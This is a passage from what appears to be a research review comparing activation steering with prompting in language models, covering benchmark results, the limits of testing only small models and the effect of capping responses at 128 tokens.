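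Steering beats prompting on some targets. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven kinds of question, and steering matched the target better than prompting on at least five. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* found that well-calibrated steering can outperform prompting on broad targets but was less reliable on specific ones. The general finding that prompting outperforms steering may therefore not hold for every kind of condition.

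### Small models and short responses

AxBench and SteerScope use models with at most 9 billion parameters, so their results don't show what would happen in larger models. The change from 2B to 9B is hard to extrapolate because prompting improved a lot with size in AxBench, but A-PSR's loss of relevance in English also fell from 0.48 to 0.20 in SteerScope. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested Qwen3.6 27B and still found that uniform steering made the text less coherent at high strengths. More targeted versions changed the activations less.

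AxBench, SteerScope and *Steerable by Design* all stop their open-ended responses at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so they would miss a steered story that stays fluent that long and then begins to repeat itself or contradict its opening. In the Qwen3.6 27B tests, responses steered towards compassion were far shorter than those of the well-behaved baseline, which averaged several hundred tokens. Cutting every response at 128 tokens would hide much of that difference.

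Longer responses would also need different judge prompts, because AxBench's relevance and fluency scales ignore whether a response explains anything.
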